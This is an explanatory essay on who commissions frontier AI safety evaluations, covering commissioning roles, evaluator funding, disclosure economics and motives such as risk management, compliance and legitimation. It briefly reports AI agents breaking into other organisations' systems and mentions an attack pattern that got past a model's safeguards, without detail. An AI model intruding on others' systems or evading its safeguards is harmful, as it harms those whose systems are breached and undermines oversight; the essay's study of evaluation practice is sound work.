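# Who Commissions AI Safety Evaluations, and Why

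## What it means to commission an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is an attempt to find out whether an AI system could do serious harm and whether the protections around it work. Most debate about these evaluations concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of their time. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the person or organisation that examines it is the evaluator. The commissioner is whoever causes the evaluation to happen by asking for it, paying for it or requiring it. Often, several parties share this role.

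### What evaluators do

Most outside evaluations so far have been capability tests, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or guide a beginner through work with a virus. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. The score depends heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Whoever sets the budget therefore partly determines how dangerous the model appears.

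In red-teaming, people attack a model to make it misbehave. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Safeguard tests use similar methods against the filters and monitors that surround a model. The UK institute's testers found one attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

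Reviews of company practice involve less testing and more reading. Reviewers go through internal documents, talk to staff and judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outsiders to criticise its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the large labs had the equipment to repeat the experiments. Buck, of the research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. He finds it odd that papers on AI auditing so often treat the two as one task, since they seem to need quite different skills.

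People also confuse evaluation, verification and audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's reported use of computing power in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard in order to assure others. For example, testing whether a model can write malware is evaluation, and checking that the developer switched on the malware filter it advertised is verification. An auditor might do both, compare the results with a standard and sign a conclusion. OpenAI uses "evaluation" more narrowly, for a single test within a wider assessment, but the broad sense is more useful for questions about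 commissioning because a developer can order a review of its practices as well as a test of its model.

### Six roles in one commission

Commissioning an AI safety evaluation involves six roles: requesting the evaluation, paying for it, setting its scope (what to test, how, and for how long), granting access to the model, controlling publication, and acting on the result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier developers currently hold most of these roles and largely decide what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. Testing does not require this arrangement, and different parties can hold different roles.

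In a hypothetical case, a developer called Halden is about to release a model, and its head of safety worries that the model could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. On Halden's behalf, she requests an evaluation from the Tessel Institute, a small biosecurity laboratory. Halden pays the $200,000 fee. The two sides discuss the scope, but Halden makes the final decision to use 150 laboratory questions, allow ten working days and hold no trial with human volunteers. Halden gives Tessel access to an early copy of the model that answers every question. Under the contract, Tessel may publish nothing without Halden's written approval. Halden includes two sentences about the test in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. Halden's release committee reads the full results and decides whether to release the model, delay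 it or add a filter.

If a charitable foundation pays the $200,000 instead, the questions, the model and the score stay the same, but Tessel no longer depends on Halden for its fee. Tessel can still lose access to Halden's next model, so it is only partly independent of Halden.

A second version of the contract also changes who publishes the results. Tessel may now publish whatever it finds, and Halden can remove only details that would help someone build a weapon. If the model turned out to be a good coach under the original contract, Halden could fix the problem or ignore it without anyone outside knowing. Under the new terms, customers, reporters and regulators would find out, and Halden knew that when it agreed to the test. The second contract is much riskier for Halden, even though the laboratory work is the same.

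Halden's original contract closely resembles OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors. Excerpts published by OpenAI require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. The confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidentiality and factual accuracy.

### The main forms

Six combinations of these roles cover most evaluations of frontier models, though details vary from deal to deal.

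| Form | Requests | Pays | Sets scope | Grants access | Controls publication | Acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted | Developer | Developer | Developer, with the evaluator | Developer | Developer approves | Developer |
| Unpaid, with cooperation | Developer or evaluator | Donors | Evaluator, with the developer | Developer | Evaluator, within agreed limits | Developer |
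| Run by government | Government | Taxpayers | Government, often with the developer | Developer, or nobody if the model is public | Government, often by agreement | Developer, sometimes government |
| Required by law | Legislature | Usually the developer | Statute and evaluator | Developer, under a duty | Depends on the statute | Developer and regulator |
| Uninvited | Evaluator | Donors or the evaluator | Evaluator | Nobody: the evaluator uses what is public | Evaluator | Whoever reads it |

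An evaluation is first-party if the developer does it internally and third-party if any other organisation does it, regardless of who pays. Internal testers have the best access, but they work for a company that also wants to ship on time, and Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

A contracted evaluation brings in outsiders but leaves the developer with most of the control. Accountants and regulators call this arrangement "auditee pays" because the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator would still like to be hired again. Developers also decide whether to commission an evaluation at all. Many mention outside testing in their safety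 frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

The non-profit METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is the best-known evaluator that works with companies' cooperation but without pay. Companies give it access and free use of their models, but it takes no compensation for its evaluations, and the METR fundraising page rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR has also kept more control over publication. It sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. Still, METR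 acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies shaped the process, which allowed a company to leave silently.

Government testers bring public money and sometimes classified expertise, but they have mostly relied on developers to give them access to unreleased models. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. The legislature then requests the audit, but the developer still hires the auditor.

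Evaluators can assess a model without an invitation or anyone's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". All three uninvited evaluations concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The weakness of uninvited evaluations is limited access. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers from public information, at first marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

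Knowing who ran an evaluation is not enough to tell which form it took. METR, for example, has run pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

### Motives, stated and underlying

A commissioner has a risk management motive when the result could change what it does, such as whether it delays a release. It has a compliance motive when a law, contract or code requires the evaluation, or when it expects such a requirement soon. It has a legitimation motive when it wants others to regard it as responsible and acceptable. None of these motives implies bad faith. A company can want public credit for a thorough test, and legislators who compel testing may care mainly about the risk.

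Sales are another reason to commission an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect a rigorous audit to help a developer win government and business customers, get insurance more easily, and provide evidence of reasonable care in court. Some developers lack the people to do all the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "supplementation" among the functions of outside assessment, meaning that a developer brings in expertise or extra staff for a busy period of testing. METR describes its purpose as providing knowledge for policy, so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. National advantage may be another reason. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models, and a government may want to know, or to advertise, how a rival country's models compare with its own.

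Because different parties can fill these roles, their motives can differ too. In the invented case, the foundation may pay because it fears a pandemic, Tessel may want the data, and Halden may want two reassuring sentences for its system card.

The stated purpose of an evaluation may differ from its underlying purpose, which is the commissioner's actual motive. OpenAI's 2025 post on outside testing mentions protection against blind spots, which sounds like risk management, and a hope to foster trust, which sounds like legitimation. Both motives could be real. The accord that the leaders of six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has a similar mix of stated aims. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories called controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future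 for everyone" and also wrote of building trust with customers and the public. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described the accord as an effort to sidestep new government rules amid public alarm, but this is a reporter's reading, and no signatory is on record as agreeing with it.

Asking commissioners directly reveals little more about their motives. A company that cared only about its reputation would give the same reasons as one that feared its own model, because talking about safety improves a company's reputation. Motives can also differ within a company. The safety staff may want to know whether the model is safe, while the lawyers want a record of the testing and the sales team wants something to show customers. Motives therefore have to be inferred from what a company does, especially when it does something that could hurt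 its business, such as testing early enough for the results to delay a release or letting the evaluator publish an adverse finding (a result that points to a credible safety problem). Even this evidence is imperfect, since a company might delay a release because it fears a lawsuit.

### From the first outside tests to the pledges of 2026

Outside testing of frontier models began informally. In March 2023 METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team warned that it could not judge GPT-4's risks reliably without testing the final version and training it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes these early exercises as informal pilots in which companies gave some non-public access and computing credits but made no formal commitments about access.

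Governments became involved next. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives the network's purpose as building trust and supporting "confident adoption". Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 participation in outside testing was still voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user did.

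Legal duties were emerging by then. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified outside evaluators, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. California followed in September with a scheme to approve independent verifiers, though Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require developers to use one.

That same month, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord had no deadlines. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing",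 according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

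## What theory predicts for each motive

The audit pledges of 2026 fit all three motives. To tell the motives apart, it helps to work out what a company would do if it had only one of them, then look for conduct that only one motive predicts. Economists and sociologists have already done much of this work, mostly in studies of consumer goods and company accounts.

### Risk management: a test is worth what it can change

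Suppose that releasing a model earns a developer $100 million, that 5% of models have a serious flaw, and that releasing a flawed model does $1 billion of harm. Releasing without testing earns $100 million and causes $50 million of expected harm, for a net value of $50 million. With a perfect test, the developer would release only the 95% of models without a serious flaw, for an average of $95 million per model tested. A developer that pays for all the harm should therefore be willing to spend up to the difference, $45 million, on the test.

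Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, define an evaluation's value of information as the fall in a firm's expected loss when the firm chooses its repairs after seeing the evaluation rather than before. They prove that an evaluation is worth nothing, however large or frequent, if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to the findings, either because it has no engineers to spare or because it fixed its schedule in advance. Their model describes a firm that has already deployed an AI agent, but the argument also applies to a developer whose launch date is fixed. One sign of the risk management motive is therefore that the commissioner sets aside time and staff to act on the results.

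A test is worth most when the choice between releasing a model and withholding it is close. If 1% of models had the flaw instead of 5%, the perfect test would be worth only 9. At 10%, releasing untested would yield nothing on average, and the test would be worth 90. Above 10%, the developer would not release an untested model, and the test's value falls, to 80 at 20%. A developer that wants to manage risk should concentrate its testing on the dangers it is least sure about, and may reasonably skip a test for a small model much like its last one.

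A test's value also depends on its accuracy. One that misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models is worth 22, about half as much as a perfect test. A developer with this motive would pay for things that make a test more accurate, such as longer runs or deeper access for the evaluator.

All of this assumes that the developer pays for the harm. Suppose instead that it pays for a tenth, and the rest falls on strangers who cannot sue. A flawed release now costs the developer 100, exactly what the release earns, so it gains nothing by holding a flawed model back. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, though it is still worth 45 to society. If the developer buys a test anyway, it must have another motive. If it were liable for half the harm, it would value the test at 20.

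The test is worth zero only if the developer's sole options are to release the model or shelve it. If the developer could fix the flaw for 30, a flawed model would earn it 70 after the repair rather than nothing, and since 5% of models have the flaw, the test would be worth 3.5. That is small, but some tests cost less. So a developer that ignores most of the harm it causes should still look for flaws it can easily fix, but should have no interest in a test that could only show it ought not to release. A developer that makes many small fixes before launch may therefore have quite weak concern for the public.

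Results also have to arrive before the decision, and they become outdated as the system changes. In Zhang and Esposito's model, the best interval between evaluations halves when the variance of these changes quadruples. In their data from 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, uncertainty about the interviewer's reliability had grown after about five weeks to match the largest change from any software update, though they call this estimate imprecise. A commissioner who tests a model only once, before launch, while the developer keeps updating it either has some other motive or is managing risk badly.

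The risk management motive predicts little about whether a developer publishes, because a developer can act on a private result as well as on a public one. But a foundation or government usually cannot change the model itself, so publishing may be the only way its evaluation can have any effect.

### Legitimation: when silence looks bad

A commissioner that wants approval has to show something to an audience. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose the seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. If the seller promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best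 by stating the true number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) likewise found that a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data discloses them all, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad.

The same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose their safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect 50, and every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish, and so on down to the worst model. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, developers that cared only about their image would publish all their results without a law requiring it.

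The prediction that firms will voluntarily disclose the quality of their products often fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind it, including free disclosure, a single measure of quality and customers who will pay for any improvement. Several of these assumptions do not hold for AI safety evaluations.

Publishing can be costly, for instance because it helps attackers or exposes trade secrets. If it costs 10 in the example above, a developer with a score of 20 earns 10 whether or not it publishes, because silent developers average 10 and customers pay that much for their models. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling remains possible unless the cost would leave some firms worse off than if they had revealed the worst possible result for free.

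Voluntary disclosure suffers more when outsiders doubt whether a developer has any results. Suppose half of all developers have run no test, and outsiders cannot tell which half. A silent developer may simply have nothing to report, so customers cannot treat silence as proof of a bad score. In the same example, customers would pay about 41 for a silent developer's model. Developers that tested and scored below 41 would stay silent, and customers could not distinguish them from those that never tested. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye's 1985 work with explaining this kind of failure and adds a case in which information ages, where holders of fresh information pay to certify it and holders of stale information keep quiet.

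The audience also has to be sceptical of silence. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average, whatever it leaves unpublished, and they note that restaurants have usually not posted their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them to. Customers of AI companies have a further reason not to punish silence, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Disclosure can even hurt a whole industry, which is how Dranove and Jin explain why cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. A frightening result for one AI model might also put people off other models.

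When the audience does not penalize developers for withholding test results, a test can pay for itself without changing any decision. Suppose a clean report brings 10 in extra sales to the developer in the earlier example, which bears a tenth of the harm. A perfect test would clear 95% of models, so it is now worth 9.5 on average to the developer, which can still release the other 5% without disclosing the test.

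### Selective publication

A developer can also commission several evaluations and publish the best one. Suppose each of three independent evaluators misses a flaw 30% of the time. The probability that all three catch it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a flawed model gets at least one clean report 66% of the time. With five evaluators, this rises to 83%.

Suppose again that 5% of models have a flaw and that sound models always pass. A reader who sees one clean report and believes there was only one test would put the chance of a flaw at 1.6%. If the developer picked that report from three, the chance is actually 3.3%. If all three reports were clean, it would be 0.14%.

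These figures assume that evaluators make independent mistakes. Evaluators who use the same public tests will tend to miss the same flaws, and if they always made the same mistakes, hiring three would help the developer no more than hiring one.

Selective reporting misleads only readers who do not know how many tests there were. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything unseen is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption works because the buyer knows how many items exist. Milgrom acknowledged that he had assumed buyers could detect concealment, and suggested that a more realistic model would make the number of items uncertain. Later theorists built similar models, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a common theme in them, which is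 that full disclosure fails when outsiders do not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

Contracts like Halden's, which bar the evaluator from publishing anything without approval, create this uncertainty. A public register of evaluations would remove much of it, even if the results stayed secret, because readers could then ask about the missing reports.

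A developer can also make itself look good by choosing the scope of an evaluation, even if it publishes everything. Suppose 20% of models have a flaw, and a customer will buy only if the chance of a flaw is at most 5%. With a perfect test, the developer can sell 80% of its models. With a weaker test that passes every sound model and also 21% of flawed ones, it can sell 84%. Just under 5% of the models that pass have the flaw, so the customer still buys, even knowing how the test works. A commissioner that wants approval would therefore choose a test just hard enough to convince its audience.

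A developer that cares mainly about its score would probably also prefer a familiar test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers gradually learn which skills each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) rewards. When the evaluator kept the benchmarks private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most of them, though it widened on a few. The paper presents its results as hypotheses, and they depend on the rules built into the simulation. Still, a developer that prefers published questions to secret ones gives some reason to suspect it cares more about the score than about what the score measures.

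### Evaluation as ceremony

Economists assume that the audience draws inferences from evidence, but some sociologists have described audiences that mostly check whether an organisation looks the way an organisation should. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many formal structures spread because society regards them as rational and proper. Organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive. But the structures may get in the way of the work, so organisations decouple the two by keeping the formal practice and doing the work without it. They then rely on confidence and good faith rather than close inspection, which might expose the gap.

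An AI developer that fitted this description would have an evaluation team, a budget and a published safety framework, but the team would have no power to delay a release. This can happen without anyone lying, because the evaluators may believe their work matters while the product managers have never planned to wait for it. Decoupling is therefore hard to detect through interviews and easier to detect from the release schedule. If the final results regularly arrive after the company has announced the launch date, the evaluation probably has little influence on the launch.

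Different kinds of legitimacy call for different evaluations. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interests, moral legitimacy rests on its sense of what is right, and cognitive legitimacy comes from people taking a practice so much for granted that its absence would seem strange. A developer courting business customers might buy a security certificate, while one worried about public anger might prefer an evaluation by a government institute or a respected non-profit. Once every rival publishes a system card, a developer may publish one mainly because not having one would look odd.

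However, copying is weak evidence of ceremony. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) observed that organisations in an established field often become alike because each is trying to deal rationally with uncertainty. A developer that does not know how to test for a new danger may borrow a rival's method because it is the best available.

Michael Power applied a similar idea to auditing itself. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort (recounted in Mökander, *Auditing of AI*, 2023). Mökander takes a kinder view, since a regular and open procedure can help parties with competing interests trust each other. The two views differ on whether the comfort is deserved. If an auditor sometimes refuses to sign, people have a reason to feel reassured when it does. If it has never refused, outsiders cannot easily tell whether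 its clients are all sound or its audits are a formality.

### Compliance: the least that the rule requires

A commissioner with only a compliance motive wants to avoid a penalty as cheaply as possible. Suppose a law requires developers to commission an annual audit and sets a fine of 20 for failing to produce a valid one. A thorough audit costs 8 and a superficial one costs 2. If regulators accept both, the developer buys the superficial one. If they reject superficial audits 30% of the time, the superficial audit costs 2 plus an expected fine of 6, the same as the thorough one. With any stricter enforcement, the thorough audit is cheaper. The quality of the evaluation therefore depends on whether the regulator can tell a good audit from a bad one, and hardly at all on the developer's view of the risk.

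Such a developer has another reason to avoid a thorough audit, because it may uncover something that the developer then has to report or fix. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information. For instance, a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. A law that required AI developers to publish every evaluation, but not to conduct any, could similarly lead them to evaluate less.

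Rules also encourage gaming. According to Dranove and Jin, hospital report cards may lead hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, and companies that must disclose one aspect of quality may cut back on the others. Mökander warns that safety audits in other industries can turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and creates a false sense of security.

Legal principle may itself favour minimal evaluation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues that when two evaluations are equally effective, only the less burdensome one counts as necessary. Equal effectiveness is hard to establish because evaluations provide several kinds of information that no single number captures, so someone has to judge whether the differences between two evaluations matter for the risk in question. A developer with a compliance motive can be expected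 to argue that they do not.

A developer can start complying with a law before it passes. Suppose building an evaluation team costs 10 now, or 20 in a rush after the law passes. A developer that thinks the law has a 60% chance of passing expects to pay 12 if it waits, so it builds the team now. If the bill stalls and the chance drops to 40%, the expected cost of waiting falls to 8, so the developer waits.

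Acting early can also influence the rule. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what later oversight can realistically demand. A developer that establishes a lenient norm may therefore face a more lenient law, while a developer that already has good evaluations may welcome a strict law that costs its rivals more. Companies sometimes want regulation because they think customers will not trust the product without it. Brundage and colleagues cite the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation leaders championed because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

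### Why people pay for audits

Financial auditing is older than AI safety evaluation, so scholars have had more time to study why people pay for it. In 1980 the accounting researcher Wanda Wallace identified three sources of demand: monitoring, information and insurance. Owners want to monitor managers they cannot watch directly, and managers may welcome this because owners would otherwise trust them with less money. Investors want reliable information when deciding where to invest. An audit also works as a kind of insurance, since investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and managers can point out that a professional approved the accounts.

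These reasons don't match the three motives one to one. Monitoring is risk management by someone other than the people running the company, such as its board or a government. Information helps customers manage their own risks, but it also serves a developer's wish for approval if the developer chooses what customers see. Law can reinforce either of these reasons. Mökander dates modern auditing to a British act of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts, so monitoring and compliance have been hard to separate from the start.

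Wallace's insurance explanation is less familiar in debates about AI. It holds that an executive may commission an evaluation for protection from blame rather than from an accident. It predicts that the executive will choose a well-known evaluator, ideally one with enough money to be worth suing. A small non-profit like the invented Tessel Institute could not compensate the victims of a pandemic, so it could offer Halden, at most, evidence that Halden had been careful.

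Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for auditing frontier AI. Audits can improve safety, because outsiders challenge groupthink and can carry good practices from one company to another. They can also give customers and investors more confidence. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, which puts the careful one at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues add that audits can give insurers the data to price AI risks, let rival countries check that each is keeping its safety commitments, and hold companies accountable to a public that increasingly suspects "safety-washing". *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) finds overlapping reasons in the wider literature, including protecting public safety, holding companies to their own promises, and helping buyers who must check a supplier's claims.

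Many of these reasons explain why society should want audits, but not why a particular company would buy one. When an auditor carries a good practice from one developer to another, most of the benefit goes to competitors. Brundage and colleagues recognise that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost and may fall behind. Governments and philanthropies therefore seem more likely than developers to commission an evaluation so that the whole field can learn from it.

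The reason for an audit also affects how demanding it must be. Brundage and colleagues point out that some audits help a private party make a decision, while others must make a promise believable to people who distrust whoever made it. A light check may be enough for a friendly customer but would not convince a rival government.

### What each motive predicts

The table assumes that the developer is the commissioner and has only one motive.

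| Decision | Risk management | Compliance | Legitimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dangers that could change the release decision or that the developer can fix; accurate tests with deep access | What the rule lists, to the lowest standard that the regulator accepts | Dangers the audience has heard of; familiar tests, just hard enough to convince |
| Timing | Early enough to delay or repair the model, and again after major changes | By the deadline, or earlier if a rule looks likely | Around a launch, a scandal or a public debate |
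| Choice of evaluator | Whoever is best at finding flaws, inside or outside the company | The cheapest evaluator who qualifies | A name the audience trusts, but preferably one unlikely to cause embarrassment |
| Publication | No strong preference; treats good and bad results alike | What the rule requires | Good results prominently; bad results vaguely or not at all, unless people would notice the gap |
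| Response to an adverse finding | Repairs, delays or cancels the release, even if no outsider knows | Fixes what the regulator could penalise | Makes a visible fix if the finding is public; otherwise keeps to its plans |

Different motives often predict the same conduct. A developer managing risk may want an independent evaluator for a more accurate result, while a developer seeking approval may want one because a sceptical audience will not believe anybody else. That developer may even give up control over publication, since a report that could never have been negative convinces nobody. Inviting a respected evaluator and letting it publish freely is therefore weaker evidence of concern about risk than it seems. Hiring a lenient evaluator is stronger evidence of motive, because it fits compliance or legitimation but defeats the purpose of risk management. Field experiments on auditors' pay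 have tested how much leniency a client can buy.

A narrow scope fits all three motives, because even a developer worried about risk will skip tests that could not change its plans. The choice of which dangers to leave out is more informative, and if the developer omits the ones it knows least about, risk management is a poor explanation. A single unpublished report reveals almost nothing about motive. Over many evaluations, though, a developer that wants approval should publish its good results more often than its bad ones, while a developer interested only in risk has no reason to treat them differently.

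Fear of legal trouble can also delay a release, so the best evidence of risk management as a motive would be a delay caused by a private test that no law required. Outsiders seldom hear about such delays.

Compliance and legitimation are hardest to tell apart while a law is pending, because both motives lead developers to commission conspicuous voluntary evaluations. If the bill fails, a developer that was only preparing for it should commission fewer, while one that wanted public approval should continue as long as the public is interested.

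## Who evaluates and who pays

It is hard to tell from a single evaluation why it was commissioned, so researchers have begun to study many together. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and funders. Developers did 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

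### Reading the funding map

Outside evaluation depends on a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and the paper reports that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some funders would make more grants than others even if grants were assigned at random. If 30 grants were randomly assigned to ten funders, the average would be three each, but the most active funder would most likely have five or six. A funder with ten grants would appear in fewer than one in 200 random assignments, so chance would be a poor explanation for it.

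Funding is probably concentrated because funders specialise and few organisations can do this work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, puts the number of such organisations at a few dozen worldwide. Foundations that worry about AI will tend to support the same ones. This concentration doesn't show that funders coordinate or steer results, but many evaluations could disappear at once if one or two large funders lost interest.

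It is also hard to say who funded a given evaluation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a funding programme for tests of AI capabilities. The grant-maker mentions LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as tests that the UK and US government institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In a case like this, a philanthropy can pay for the questions, taxpayers for the testing, and the developer for the model. The philanthropy helped make the evaluation possible but may not have known which models the institutes would test.

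A count of evaluations also gives a rushed test the same weight as a thorough one. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but ended up with four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR describes. SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard also covers evaluators' conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, offers a template for describing the circumstances of an outside audit. If evaluators routinely filled in such forms, researchers could count days of testing and levels of access as well as names.

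The largest gap is in the system cards, because developers decide what goes into them. If developers left out one outside evaluation for every two they listed, the true internal share would be 59%. If they instead left out one internal evaluation for every one they listed, it would be 81%. The second omission seems more likely, since engineers test a model throughout its training and have no reason to write up every run, so the internal share of 68% may well be too low.

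Outside evaluators also keep information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, which cover funding and relationships with AI companies as well as access to models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and when the tests will take place, and they refer to the work by a codename. If the developer then drops the model or leaves the test out of its system card, a researcher who counts public documents will miss the test.

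A high share of internal evaluations is consistent with all three motives. Internal testers suit a developer that wants to find flaws because they have the best access, and they suit one that wants to avoid public embarrassment because they are less likely to cause it. A developer that only wants to comply with the law has had little reason to hire outsiders, since laws have so far seldom required them. The counts would be more informative if they also showed which evaluations had delayed or changed a release.

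### Developers and outsiders on social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined evaluations of everyday harms and costs. It left out joint reports with METR, the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research because these mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons. Its seven topics were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. It covered 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties.

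The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the topic and 1 if it mentioned it only vaguely, such as by stating that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, such as a bare percentage on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers adjusted the rules to credit information on hardware and resource use. One person scored each item, and a second independently scored 390 of them.

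First-party reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations 2.64. Third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven topics. After adjusting for differences between developers, countries and regions, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 100 times lower for first-party reports, depending on the topic.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper on bias found this way will almost certainly describe its bias tests in detail. A developer's report is included because the developer released a model, and it scores zero on any topic it skips. Third-party papers were probably not scored this way, since their average of 2.64 would be hard to reach if a paper on bias also scored zero for omitting carbon emissions. The figures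 therefore support the claim that outsiders who study a topic describe it much more fully than developers do, but not that a typical model gets thorough outside scrutiny on all seven topics. Third parties mostly studied popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, and gave little attention to the rest.

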